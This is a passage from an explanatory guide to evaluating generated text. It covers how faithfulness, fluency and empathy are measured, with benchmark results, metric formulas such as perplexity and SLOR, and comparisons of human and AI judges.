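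Whether an omission counts as an error depends on the task. Reiter says a translation should convey everything in the original, but a report on a large dataset has to select, so he judges the accuracy of such reports by precision alone. Under the definition of faithfulness used here, omissions belong to a separate aspect, *completeness*, unless they change the meaning of what remains. For example, if a leaflet permits a medicine only for adults and a chatbot tells a parent that the medicine is safe, the answer is broader than the leaflet supports because it omits the age limit.

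Scoring precision alone does have a serious weakness, since a system can do well by writing very little. "Aldo's serves Italian food" has a precision of 100%. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured this effect with data from Formula 1 races. Six language models explained decisions such as the timing of a pit stop, and rules applied to the race data produced a complete list of the facts that each explanation should contain. In Portuguese, two of the models compared as follows:

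| | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so it is low if either of them is low. Grok had the highest precision of the six models and the lowest F1, which shows that precision doesn't predict coverage. But its precision was only 0.001 higher than GPT-5.5's, and in English it had the best F1. When the prompt told five of the models to state every fact they could support, their average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

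A simpler safeguard is to count the supported claims as well as calculate their share of the total. In one comparison in *VERITYGATE* (2026), a small model described structured data with and without an organized list of the evidence. Without the list, a larger share of its claims passed the checks (26.1% against 19.7%), but it made fewer claims, so it produced an average of 1.29 verified claims instead of 1.60.

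FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, disqualifies evasive answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The document supports this answer, but the benchmark counts it as inaccurate because it does not address the request. This stops models from raising their scores with evasive answers, though a low score may then mean either invented claims or empty answers.

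### When the source is wrong

*The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in generating text from data, in which the organizers deliberately made some inputs false by swapping names. One such input gives Lady Gaga's year of birth as 1961. The sentence "Lady Gaga was born in 1961" is faithful to that input even though it is false, and correcting the year to 1986 would make it unfaithful.

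In ordinary use, a source is more likely to be out of date. If Aldo's has raised its prices since the record was made, the company should correct the database instead of the text generator.

Evaluators can label where each claim came from and whether it is true. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), models answered questions about city districts from a written brief, and the evaluators noted whether each claim came from the brief and whether it was correct. One answer misread the brief and gave the wrong number of restaurants, although the brief listed 79. The same answer included an invented station count, which was also wrong and did not appear in the brief.

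### Why word overlap misses errors

ROUGE only counts shared words, so it can miss a serious error. Suppose the reference text is "Aldo's is a cheap Italian restaurant by the river and is not family-friendly", which has 13 words, and a system outputs the same sentence without "not". All 12 words of the output appear in the reference, so its score on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, is 2 × 12 / (12 + 13) = 0.96 out of 1. The accurate sentence "An inexpensive riverside trattoria, Aldo's does not suit families" scores 0.18 because it shares only "Aldo's" and "not" with the reference.

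Changing one number in a 60-word summary has the same effect, because the other 59 words still match. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, explain that these metrics weight all words equally, including connectives, although a few words carry most of the meaning.

Metrics based on embeddings, such as BERTScore, compare numerical representations of words, so they can recognize that "cheap" and "inexpensive" are similar. But sentences on the same subject also get similar representations when they state different facts. The raw scores are also easy to misread. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to Reddit questions with people's replies. The answers got BERTScores of 85% to 87%, but answers to entirely different questions scored only 1 to 3 points lower.

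Both kinds of metric did poorly on faithfulness in the GEM task too. Across six English systems, BLEU correlated more closely with human scores for grammar and fluency than with human accuracy scores. BERTScore ranked the systems in the same order as BLEU.

### The main automatic methods

#### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two passages, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. These outcomes correspond to supported, contradicted and unsupported. If the premise is the record for Aldo's and the hypothesis is "Aldo's is family-friendly", a good model would return a high probability of contradiction.

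These models are small and need little compute, but developers trained the early ones on pairs of single sentences. For a long source document, an evaluator has to split the text, score each claim against the pieces and combine the results. This method can miss support spread over several pieces. To make up for a shortage of human-labeled examples, developers trained newer detectors such as MiniCheck on artificial errors that GPT-4 wrote.

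#### Question answering

In this method, one model writes questions about the text, and another answers them twice, once from the text and once from the source. The score is the share of questions whose two answers match. For example, "Is Aldo's family-friendly?" would get "yes" from the description and "no" from the record. Questions written from the source, such as "Where is Aldo's?", can also reveal details that the text omits.

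The method depends on both models performing well. If no question covers the terrace, the invented award goes unnoticed, and a wrong answer can make a faithful text look unfaithful. Malin and colleagues add that the method works best for facts stated outright in the source and needs a lot of computation.

#### Claim-by-claim checking

A language model can carry out the procedure from the restaurant example. It takes the text and the source and returns a list of claims with a verdict for each. In *WinSyn*, the judge also gives a short reason and identifies the passage that supports the claim, so a person can check its work.

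Faithfulness checks often make the mistake of comparing each claim with only one passage. In *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant often combined several documents in one claim, and the judge that scored faithfulness gave no credit for such claims even when they were correct. The judge also lacked some of the passages the assistant had used. The assistant scored no better on faithfulness than a simpler system, but these two flaws would have made any real improvement hard to detect.

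#### Error-span marking

*OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) uses an AI judge to mark the exact words that are wrong. The judge receives the source, the text and the definition of one aspect, then returns an overall score and a list of errors. Each error includes the words concerned, an explanation and a severity from 1 to 5. For Aldo's, the judge should mark "family-friendly" and "award-winning terrace". Five open-weight models do this independently, and a sixth merges their lists.

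On two older sets of news summaries, the averaged scores of the five models correlated at 0.68 with human labels for consistency, compared with 0.64 for scores given directly by GPT-4 and 0.17 for ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap. The summaries came from systems that predate today's language models, so the figures mainly show how much more closely model judges matched human labels than word overlap did.

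Marking spans makes verdicts easy to check and may also help a judge keep to one aspect. But a judge can only mark words that are in the text, so omissions, such as the missing riverside location, need a separate completeness check.

### How well detectors work

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on four datasets of summaries with human labels. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a detector accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Random guessing gives 50%.

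| Detector | How it read the summary | Average of four datasets | Hardest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 (110 million parameters) | By claim | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | By claim | 71.2% | 60.1% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | As a whole | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | By claim | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | As a whole | 77.4% | 62.5% |

Four of the seven specially trained detectors did better when checking summaries claim by claim, including HHEM-2.1, which averaged 65.8% on whole summaries. The large MiniCheck and GPT-4o did better on whole summaries, although GPT-4o's prompts also differed, so its result may not come from splitting alone. Splitting a text into claims is therefore not always worth the extra work for an overall verdict. The figures in the last column are low because that dataset, the hardest, consists of article summaries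 on which earlier detectors had often disagreed.

Tamber and colleagues obtained much better results by showing the judge labeled examples. For each summary to be judged, their FaithJudge method supplies nine other summaries of the same article, along with the errors that people found in them. On the hardest dataset, o3-mini reached 84.0% with these examples, while its best result without them was 68.8%. On business descriptions generated from structured data, the examples raised balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 85.1%. The method needs human labels for every source, so it suits a fixed benchmark much better than a chatbot that gets new questions every day.

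Stronger models help too. In the study by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5 reached 83.6% when it could consult web pages the annotators had collected, against 60.8% for MiniCheck. It caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and a quarter of its warnings were false. These results cover the easier part of the task, because the team left out the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences.

Benchmarks have to rely on judges of about this quality. FACTS Grounding v2 averages the verdicts of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best in a comparison with human labels on 320 responses. Judging by the published figures, GPT-5 caught about two thirds of the responses with claims that the document did not support. It also rejected 27% of the responses that people had accepted. A model's score on the benchmark is therefore a rough estimate, even when the stated margin of error is only 2 points.

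### How often models are unfaithful

The published rates vary enormously, partly because of these differences in method. Ding and colleagues' annotators found that 6% of GPT-5's summary sentences were unfaithful, compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for the small Qwen3-8B. Two other benchmarks count whole responses, and they disagree about the same models:

| | Unfaithful or invalid, FaithJudge | Failed, FACTS Grounding v2 |
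|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% | 54.4% |

The first column comes from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), and the second is derived from the accuracy that Cheng and colleagues report. FACTS uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words) and requires long responses, which leave more room for error. Its judges also reject many acceptable responses, while FaithJudge tends to miss errors. A figure such as "hallucinates 7% of the time" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

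Newer models were sometimes less faithful than older ones. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the combined FACTS ranking but scored 69.0% on grounding, below its predecessor's 74.2%. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, below GPT-5's 69.6%. All of these models now have successors, so the figures are dated, but a developer who switches to a newer model should measure its faithfulness again.

### Data-to-text results from GEM

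The GEM task separated additions from omissions. Systems turned small sets of facts, between two and seven at a time, into text. Crowdworkers scored the results from 1 to 7 for *No-Omissions* (all the information is in the text) and *No-Additions* (only that information is in the text), and also for grammar and fluency. Four AI judges received the same instructions. Three of the six English systems that took part throughout got these average scores:

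| System | No-Omissions (people / AI) | No-Additions (people / AI) | Fluency (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST: rules and a large language model | 5.89 / 6.85 | 5.66 / 6.80 | 5.98 |
| RDFpyrealb: rules only | 5.57 / 6.78 | 5.24 / 6.73 | 4.60 |
| DCU-NLG-Small: rules and a small rewording model | 4.47 / 5.46 | 4.31 / 5.92 | 5.07 |

RDFpyrealb, which uses handwritten rules, was the least fluent of the six systems but fairly accurate. DCU-NLG-Small also starts from handwritten rules, but a small model then rewords the result. Its text was more fluent than RDFpyrealb's but much less accurate, so the rewording probably damaged the content.

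A system could also rank differently on the two accuracy scores. On a familiar kind of data, the system that used GPT-4 came first of seven for No-Additions (5.62) but fifth for No-Omissions (5.33). Much like Grok in the Formula 1 study, it added little but left things out.

False inputs lowered the scores somewhat. SaarLST's No-Additions score fell from 5.88 on true data to 5.33 on data with swapped names, while the score of RDFpyrealb, a purely rule-based system, barely changed (5.27 to 5.19). Language models may drift toward what they learned in training, which a rule-based system can't do. People may also find deliberately false statements harder to check.

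The AI judges, which included GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, gave scores about a point higher than people did, but ranked the systems almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94 for each accuracy criterion. For single English texts, the correlation was mostly between 0.4 and 0.5. The judges could therefore help people choose between systems, but not decide whether a particular text was safe to publish.

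### How far to trust human labels

All of these comparisons treat human labels as correct. Agreement between the GEM raters was reasonable. In English, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64 for No-Omissions and 0.67 for No-Additions; in Spanish, it was 0.84 and 0.85. But the organizers had dismissed raters who agreed too little with the others, which raises these figures. They also suspect that some of the Spanish raters used language models.

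Raters can also agree and still miss errors. Most summary datasets give each summary one label, and in principle a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) investigated whether people apply this rule in *Averaging Bias*. They had five language models label every sentence in four datasets, then combined the labels by minimum and by mean. The minimum follows the rule because it is 0 if any sentence fails, while the mean gives partial credit.

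The human labels correlated more closely with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. Model errors could also produce this pattern, since a single false alarm can change the minimum, so the team checked a sample by hand and found the models accurate enough for the comparison to hold.

More direct evidence comes from summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models marked the same sentence or sentences as unfaithful. These made up 2% to 40% of the human-approved summaries, depending on the dataset. An annotator reviewed 78 of the disputed sentences and found 61 unfaithful.

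*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Two members of the team re-examined disputed labels in two datasets, including SummEval. They sided with the models in all 34 SummEval cases where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both found an error in a summary labeled faithful, and in 21 of 29 cases where both models had accepted a summary labeled unfaithful. The reviewers had read the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them. They agreed with each other in 83% of the SummEval cases before discussing them.

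If human labels are too lenient, a detector that misses the same errors will appear more accurate than a stricter one. Zhang and colleagues warn that training on such labels could make new models too lenient as well. Labeling each sentence separately should reduce the problem but may not remove it. The team repeated its analysis on two datasets with sentence-level human labels and found unsupported claims in some sentences marked faithful.

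## Fluency: judging the sentences by themselves

Raters can score fluency from the text alone, because a sentence reads equally well whether or not it is true. Hiding the source from them is often the better design, because a rater who checks the source and finds an invented fact may mark down the whole text, including its fluency. It also saves reading time. In the GEM task, raters saw the data next to each text and scored accuracy as well, so content errors may have lowered some fluency scores.

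A rater who sees only the text could mistake an unfamiliar name for a typing error. Some of GEM's inputs, for example, were fictional and used names such as Wonyer Lator. The instructions should tell raters to accept unfamiliar names as correct.

### Fluency and its neighbors

Several other aspects also concern how a text reads. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot writes, "If you miss a dose, skip it and take the next one at the usual time." Each of these versions changes mainly one thing:

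| What changes | Altered text |
|---|---|
| Grammaticality | If you misses a dose, skip it and take the next one at the usual time. |
| Fluency | If there is a missing of a dose by you, skip it and do the taking of the next one at the time that is usual. |
| Readability | In the event of a missed administration, omit it and resume the regimen at the next scheduled interval. |
| Simplicity | If you miss a dose, skip it. Take the next one at the usual time. |
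| Coherence | If you miss a dose, skip it and take the next one at the usual time. The tablets are therefore white. |

The second version breaks no rule of grammar, but no native speaker would write it. The third is natural English to a doctor but hard for many patients to read, so its readability depends on the reader. Formulas such as Flesch Reading Ease estimate readability from words per sentence and syllables per word. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, warn that these formulas can mislead.

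The fourth version is simpler than the original and no less fluent. Raters may still prefer the longer original because it sounds more sophisticated. To guard against this, *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) instructs raters to treat simple English as equally valid.

In the last version both sentences are fine, but the second doesn't follow from the first. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* makes the same distinction, applying fluency to individual sentences and coherence to all of them together. Other definitions of fluency are broader. GEM's raters, for example, scored whether a text "flows well and is easy to read" and whether its parts connect naturally, which also covers some readability and coherence.

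Even with clear definitions, a badly broken sentence can be hard to classify. One program for shortening sentences produced "Even $15 was The HSUS." A rater could call this grammatical but meaningless, or garbled. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018) found in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* that one rater gave some shortened sentences the top score for fluency and the lowest for content, while another rater scored them the opposite way.

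### A scale or a count of errors

Many fluency rubrics describe each level of their scale. In *LingGen* (2024), a text scores 5 if it has no grammatical errors and is effortless to read. It scores 4 if it has slightly awkward phrasing, as in "she took a walk in the park for enjoying the weather", and 3 if a reader has to reread parts of it. Raters must ignore factual correctness. They must also cap the score at 3 when the logic is flawed, even if the grammar is perfect, so the score also depends on coherence.

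More levels don't necessarily make a scale more precise. *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate* (2023) uses a scale with ten levels. Texts at levels 4 and 5 both have some grammatical errors, but the expression is "acceptable" at level 4 and "generally clear" at level 5, so two careful raters could easily assign the same text different levels.

The alternative is to count errors by type and severity. A simple version might cover grammar, spelling, wrong words and accidental repetition. Raters would give 1 point for an error that readers notice but read past, and 5 points for one that makes them stop and reread. They would then divide the total by the length of the text, since longer texts have more room for errors.

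The two methods catch different faults, as these invented passages show:

- "The museum opens at nine. The museum closes at five. The museum has a café. The museum has a shop."
- "The museum, which open at nine, has a café and a shop where visitors can buys postcards."

The monotonous passage has no errors, so it gets 0 points. The other has two minor errors in 17 words, or about 12 points per 100 words. On a 1 to 5 scale, a rater might well give both passages a 3, or prefer the one with the errors because it flows better.

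This difference follows from the classification by Belz and colleagues, which treats grammaticality as a matter of correctness and fluency as a matter of goodness. A text without errors can still become more fluent, though not more grammatical. Counting errors therefore suits grammaticality and shows a developer exactly what to fix. A scale is better for rhythm, variety and naturalness, though two raters may give the same score for different reasons.

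### Probability as a measure of fluency

A language model can also measure fluency without a rubric. It assigns a probability to each word of a sentence, given the words before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole sentence, p_model(S). Natural sentences tend to get higher probabilities than garbled ones. Because the products are tiny, evaluators work with their natural logarithms, which are negative.

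The best-known measure of this kind is *perplexity*, where |S| is the number of words and a lower value is supposed to mean better fluency:

perplexity(S) = exp(−ln p_model(S) / |S|)

If ln p_model(S) is −24 for the 12-word sentence "He is a citizen of France, although he was born in Belgium", the perplexity is exp(24 / 12), or about 7.4. On average, each word was about as hard to predict as a random pick from seven words.

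Dividing by the number of words is necessary because each added word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a long sentence would otherwise score worse than an equally fluent short one.

Perplexity doesn't correct for rare words. Kann and colleagues give the example of replacing "France" with "Tuvalu". The sentence is just as fluent, but it becomes less probable because texts seldom mention Tuvalu. They therefore proposed a measure that linguists had already used to predict how acceptable people find a sentence, the *syntactic log-odds ratio* (SLOR):

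SLOR(S) = (ln p_model(S) − ln p_unigram(S)) / |S|

Here p_unigram(S) is the product of the words' overall frequencies, regardless of context. If ln p_unigram(S) is −60 for the sentence about France, then:

SLOR = (−24 − (−60)) / 12 = 3.0

A higher SLOR is better. A SLOR of 3.0 means that the words were on average about 20 times (e³) as probable in this sentence as they are in general. Suppose "Tuvalu" lowers both logarithms by 4. Perplexity worsens from 7.4 to 10.3, but SLOR stays at (−28 + 64) / 12 = 3.0.

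Kann and colleagues tested these measures on 2,955 outputs from four text-shortening programs, using fluency ratings that people had given on a scale from 1 to 3. SLOR correlated with the ratings at 0.45, compared with 0.40 for the log-probability corrected only for length and 0.33 for perplexity, ignoring the minus sign that arises because lower perplexity is better. ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, reached 0.43, but it needed several human-written references for each text.

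SLOR can overcorrect, however. A good model may expect the name of a country after "citizen of", so "Tuvalu" might lower ln p_model(S) by only 2. SLOR would then rise to (−26 + 64) / 12, or about 3.2, and reward the sentence for containing a rare word. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, found this pattern in the Pythia and OPT models. They let the data determine how strongly to correct for frequency and length, using people's ratings of 1,450 English sentences from a linguistics journal:

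score(S) = (ln p_model(S) − β ln p_unigram(S) + γ) / |S|

SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. The best β was below 1 for every model and generally lower for larger ones, which predict rare words better from context. The best γ was always positive, so dividing by length alone favors long sentences too much. The new formula raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17. That closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and 0.86, the correlation between two random halves of the human raters.

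No single correction suits every model. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that for some models newer than those first used with SLOR, a different correction called PenLP, which adjusts for length, matched human ratings best.

### Where probabilities mislead

A probability measures how predictable a text is, which is only partly a matter of how well it reads.

The difference is clearest when text is repeated. Suppose a program prints the sentence about France twice. The second copy is easy to predict, so it might lower ln p_model(S) only from −24 to −26, while ln p_unigram(S) doubles to −120. Perplexity improves from 7.4 to 3.0 and SLOR from 3.0 to 3.9, although the text has become worse. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this effect of repetition on perplexity in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*. They also found that short texts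 tend to get worse perplexity than long ones, and that punctuation can change the result considerably.

Good writing can be unpredictable too. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for making models write about a chosen topic. One model, trained to write about socks, described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Texts in this style had high perplexity. Another model, pushed to write about carrots, kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is highly predictable.

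Across 48 combinations of model and method, average perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with an AI judge's fluency scores. The *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with those scores. Two copies of the carrot sentence contain 6 different words out of 20, a ratio of 0.30, while the sock description contains 12 out of 13, a ratio of 0.92.

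The type-token ratio did well because repetition was the main fault in these texts. It can't detect bad grammar, since shuffling the words of a sentence leaves the ratio unchanged. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be sensitive enough to detect subtler faults.

A metric can also combine predictability with variety. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) squares the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct and divides the result by the logarithm of perplexity. The sentence about France scores 1² / 2 = 0.5. When it is printed twice, only 12 of its 23 pairs are distinct, and the score falls to about 0.25. The metric penalizes repetition, but the high perplexity of an original style still lowers the score.

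Dialect is likely to cause a similar problem. Many people in the American South say "We might could go tomorrow", which is natural and grammatical in their dialect. A model trained mostly on standard English would probably give it a low probability. SLOR wouldn't help, because the words are common and only their combination is rare. Human raters can make the same mistake, so a rubric should state which variety of the language the text is supposed to be in.

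### How closely automatic scores match human ratings

Trained metrics generally match human fluency ratings better than word-overlap metrics do, but the match is moderate. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?*, compared metrics on eight datasets of summaries, dialogue and texts generated from data. UniEval, a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about text quality, had correlations between 0.24 and 0.52 with human fluency ratings. The correlations for BLEU, which measures word overlap, ranged from −0.16 to 0.32.

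UniEval scores fluency from the generated text alone. GPTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities and was also given the source in these tests, did worse than UniEval on seven of the eight datasets. This is consistent with the argument for hiding the source when scoring fluency, although the two metrics also differ in other ways.

A metric that matches general ratings isn't necessarily good at finding errors. When Sheng and colleagues inserted subject-verb agreement errors, GPTScore detected them more reliably than UniEval.

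For AI judges, the GEM task provides a larger comparison. Sedoc and colleagues report these average scores, out of 7, for the six English systems that took part throughout:

| System | Grammaticality (people / AI) | Fluency (people / AI) |
|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 6.04 / 6.97 | 5.98 / 6.95 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.85 / 6.92 | 5.78 / 6.87 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.79 / 6.95 | 5.75 / 6.93 |
| OSU-CompLing | 5.15 / 6.75 | 5.23 / 6.82 |
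| DCU-NLG-Small | 5.09 / 6.75 | 5.07 / 6.61 |
| RDFpyrealb | 4.44 / 5.88 | 4.60 / 5.85 |

The AI judges ranked the systems almost as people did, with correlations of 0.94 for fluency and 0.89 for grammaticality. For single texts, the correlations were mostly between 0.4 and 0.5 in English and between 0.3 and 0.4 in Spanish. As with faithfulness, the judges were much better at comparing systems than at assessing single texts.

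Raters ranked the six systems in the same order for grammaticality and fluency, and in Spanish the two scores correlated at 0.97. Either the systems that made fewer errors also wrote more naturally, or raters didn't distinguish the two criteria. Either way, the second score added very little to the comparison of systems.

Macocco and colleagues checked a newer AI judge, OLMo2-32B, against their own ratings on a scale from 0 to 2. The judge gave the same fluency score as the human rater for 1,004 of 1,188 texts (85%, kappa 0.62). Many of the texts had obvious faults, such as endless repetition, which made the task easier than comparing two good writers.

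### The ceiling effect

When nearly every text is fluent, scores bunch at the top of the scale (a *ceiling effect*). Correlation and agreement then fall even if raters are as careful as before.

Suppose two raters label texts as fluent or not fluent, and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the other. They will give the same label to 90.5% of the texts (0.95² + 0.05²), however many of the texts are really fluent. Their kappa changes greatly, though:

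| Share of texts that are really fluent | Raters agree | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 0.81 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 82.8% | 0.45 |
| 99% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 0.14 |

With so few bad texts, the raters' occasional mistakes make up a large part of the "not fluent" labels. Correlation also falls, because it depends on differences between texts and hardly any real differences remain. This happens whenever the texts are similar in quality, even if that quality is low. In the study by Kann and colleagues, SLOR correlated with human ratings at 0.45 across all four programs, but only at 0.26 to 0.36 within the output of a single program.

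The AI judges in GEM gave the top three systems average fluency scores between 6.87 and 6.95 out of 7, and they often gave the maximum. On the familiar kind of data, they couldn't reliably separate four systems on grammaticality, although people rated the one that used GPT-4 clearly higher than the others.

The ceiling may also help explain why GEM's English raters agreed less on fluency (an alpha of 0.43) and grammaticality (0.47) than on the accuracy criteria (about 0.65). It can't be the whole explanation, because the Spanish raters gave higher fluency scores and still had an alpha of 0.72, though some may have used language models. Judging fluency is probably also more subjective than checking a text against a table of facts.

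An evaluator who finds a low kappa should therefore check the distribution of scores before blaming the raters. Reporting the share of identical scores alongside kappa helps. Showing raters two texts at a time and asking which reads better can also reveal small differences that a rating scale misses.

### What fluency scores are still good for

A high fluency score does little to distinguish a strong model from its competitors in standard English, because they will score about the same. Ito and colleagues note that the errors separating good systems have become increasingly subtle.

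Systems can now score higher than human writers for fluency. On GEM's familiar, true data, human-written texts from an earlier competition averaged 5.41, compared with 6.29 for the system that used GPT-4. The writers had worked under constraints meant to keep the content accurate, which may have made their sentences less natural. But human-written texts usually ranked at or near the top in the earlier competitions, so raters' standards may have risen as systems improved. If so, fluency scores from 2017 and 2024 aren't directly comparable.

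A low score is still informative, particularly after a developer has changed a model. Some of the methods that Macocco and colleagues tested alter a model's internal activations. On models without instruction tuning, these methods often brought up the intended topic but made the text much less fluent. A developer who checked only the topic would have missed the drop in fluency. On instruction-tuned models, fluency stayed near the maximum, but the methods barely worked.

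Systems also still differ in fluency in languages with less training data. Developers often train models for these languages on text translated from English, which can lead to *translationese*, unnatural wording carried over from the original language. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) studied this in Norwegian in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. They trained one version of a model on machine-translated answers and another by reinforcement learning on its own answers, without training it to imitate translations. Five native speakers compared pairs of outputs for fluency and preferred the second version 67.5% of the time. Samuel and colleagues point out that models trained on translations can do well on standard benchmarks, so those tests may not reveal the problem.

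Evaluators in such languages also need their own tests. For Danish, *DaLA* (2025) provides 14 ways to damage a correct sentence, based on common errors in real Danish. A developer can use the damaged sentences to check whether a model or metric recognizes these errors.

Small and rule-based systems still vary a great deal in their GEM scores. In Spanish, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write the language directly scored 6.58, while DCU-NLG-Small, which passed its English output through a small translation model, scored 5.72. A third system used Google Translate and scored 6.53, so translation doesn't always lower the score that much.

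Both metrics and raters may apply the wrong norms to specialized writing. Kann and colleagues trained their language models on news, and SLOR beat the word-overlap metrics in every genre except letters. In *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019), SLOR also did poorly on sentences from language learners' essays, where the number of misspellings helped to predict people's ratings. For a contract or a doctor's letter, an evaluator should choose raters who regularly read such texts, and check any metric against their ratings before relying on it.

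## Empathy: judging how a reply responds to a person's feelings

To score a reply for empathy, a rater has to know what the other person said and judge what would suit that person's situation. For example, "I'm so sorry, that must be devastating" is a reasonable reply to someone whose dog has just died, but it sounds sarcastic when said to someone whose train is ten minutes late.

Raters can use a leaflet to check whether a patient may take two tablets, but no document settles an empathy score. Careful raters may disagree about whether a message is a request for comfort or for advice. They also have only the wording to go by, not any feeling behind it.

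### Four frameworks

Researchers haven't agreed on one set of criteria for empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares four such sets, each with its own collection of conversations in which one side shares a problem and the other tries to help.

| Framework | Conversations | Scale | What raters judge |
|---|---|---|---|
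| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats between crowdworkers about an emotional situation | 1 to 5 | Whether the replies show an understanding of the person's feelings (empathy), suit the conversation (relevance) and are easy to understand (fluency) |
| EPITOME | Reddit posts about mental health, each with one reply | 0 to 2 | Whether the reply expresses warmth or concern (emotional reactions), tries to learn more (explorations) and communicates understanding (interpretations) |
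| Perceived Empathy | A personal story and one written reply | 1 to 7 | How far the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; how much emotional support and practical advice it gives; how much effort went into it |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats in which a person supports an AI that plays someone with trouble at work | 1 to 5 | Three behaviors to show and three to avoid |

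EPITOME and Lend an Ear mostly assess what a reply does. Perceived Empathy asks raters to predict how someone else would feel when reading the reply and to guess how hard the writer tried. Empathetic Dialogues has only one question about empathy. A high empathy score can therefore mean quite different things depending on the framework.

### Scoring a reply on six behaviors

Suppose someone writes, "I didn't get the promotion. I worked toward it for two years, and now I feel like a fool for trying." A friend replies, "I'm sorry, two years is a long time to work for something. No wonder it hurts. The same thing happened to me once. You should ask your manager for feedback." A rater might score the reply on Lend an Ear's six behaviors like this:

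| Behavior | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *To show* | | |
| Validating emotions | 4 | "No wonder it hurts" accepts the feeling |
| Encouraging elaboration | 1 | The friend asks nothing |
| Demonstrating understanding | 3 | The reply mentions the two years but not the feeling of foolishness |
| *To avoid* | | |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 4 | The person did not ask what to do |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 2 | One sentence about the friend's own experience |
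| Dismissing emotions | 1 | Nothing plays down the disappointment |

A later study, *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), calculated an overall score by adding the scores for the three behaviors to show and subtracting those for the other three, which gives a range of −12 to 12. The friend's reply scores (4 + 1 + 3) − (4 + 2 + 1) = 1. If the friend replaced the last two sentences with "What's been the hardest part?", the scores might become 4, 4 and 3 for the behaviors to show and 1 for each of the others, giving an overall score of 8.

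This total weights all six behaviors equally, although many people would consider dismissing someone's feelings worse than giving unwanted advice.

A well-meant reply can also dismiss a person's feelings. In an example from the 2025 study's instructions to its AI judges, a 52-year-old who has just lost a job feels scared, and the supporter answers that 52 is still young and asks about unemployment benefits. According to the instructions, this reassurance skips over the person's fear and shock.

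Lend an Ear suits conversations in which a person mainly wants to be heard. A customer who has missed a tablet also needs to know what to do, so a pharmacy should change the rubric to penalize only advice that the customer doesn't want. The pharmacy would also need a rule for remarks like "almost everyone misses a tablet now and then". The experts in the 2025 study marked "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something everybody has. Yet the AI judges' instructions recommend "We all need help sometimes" as a way to make someone feel normal. In the recommended reply, that remark comes after an acknowledgment that the person's hesitation is understandable, which probably keeps it from seeming dismissive.

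### How closely experts, crowdworkers and AI judges agree

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each framework, 200 in all, and collected scores on the frameworks' 21 questions. Three communication experts, who also co-wrote the study, and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each rated every conversation independently. The crowdworkers' ratings mostly came from the original datasets.

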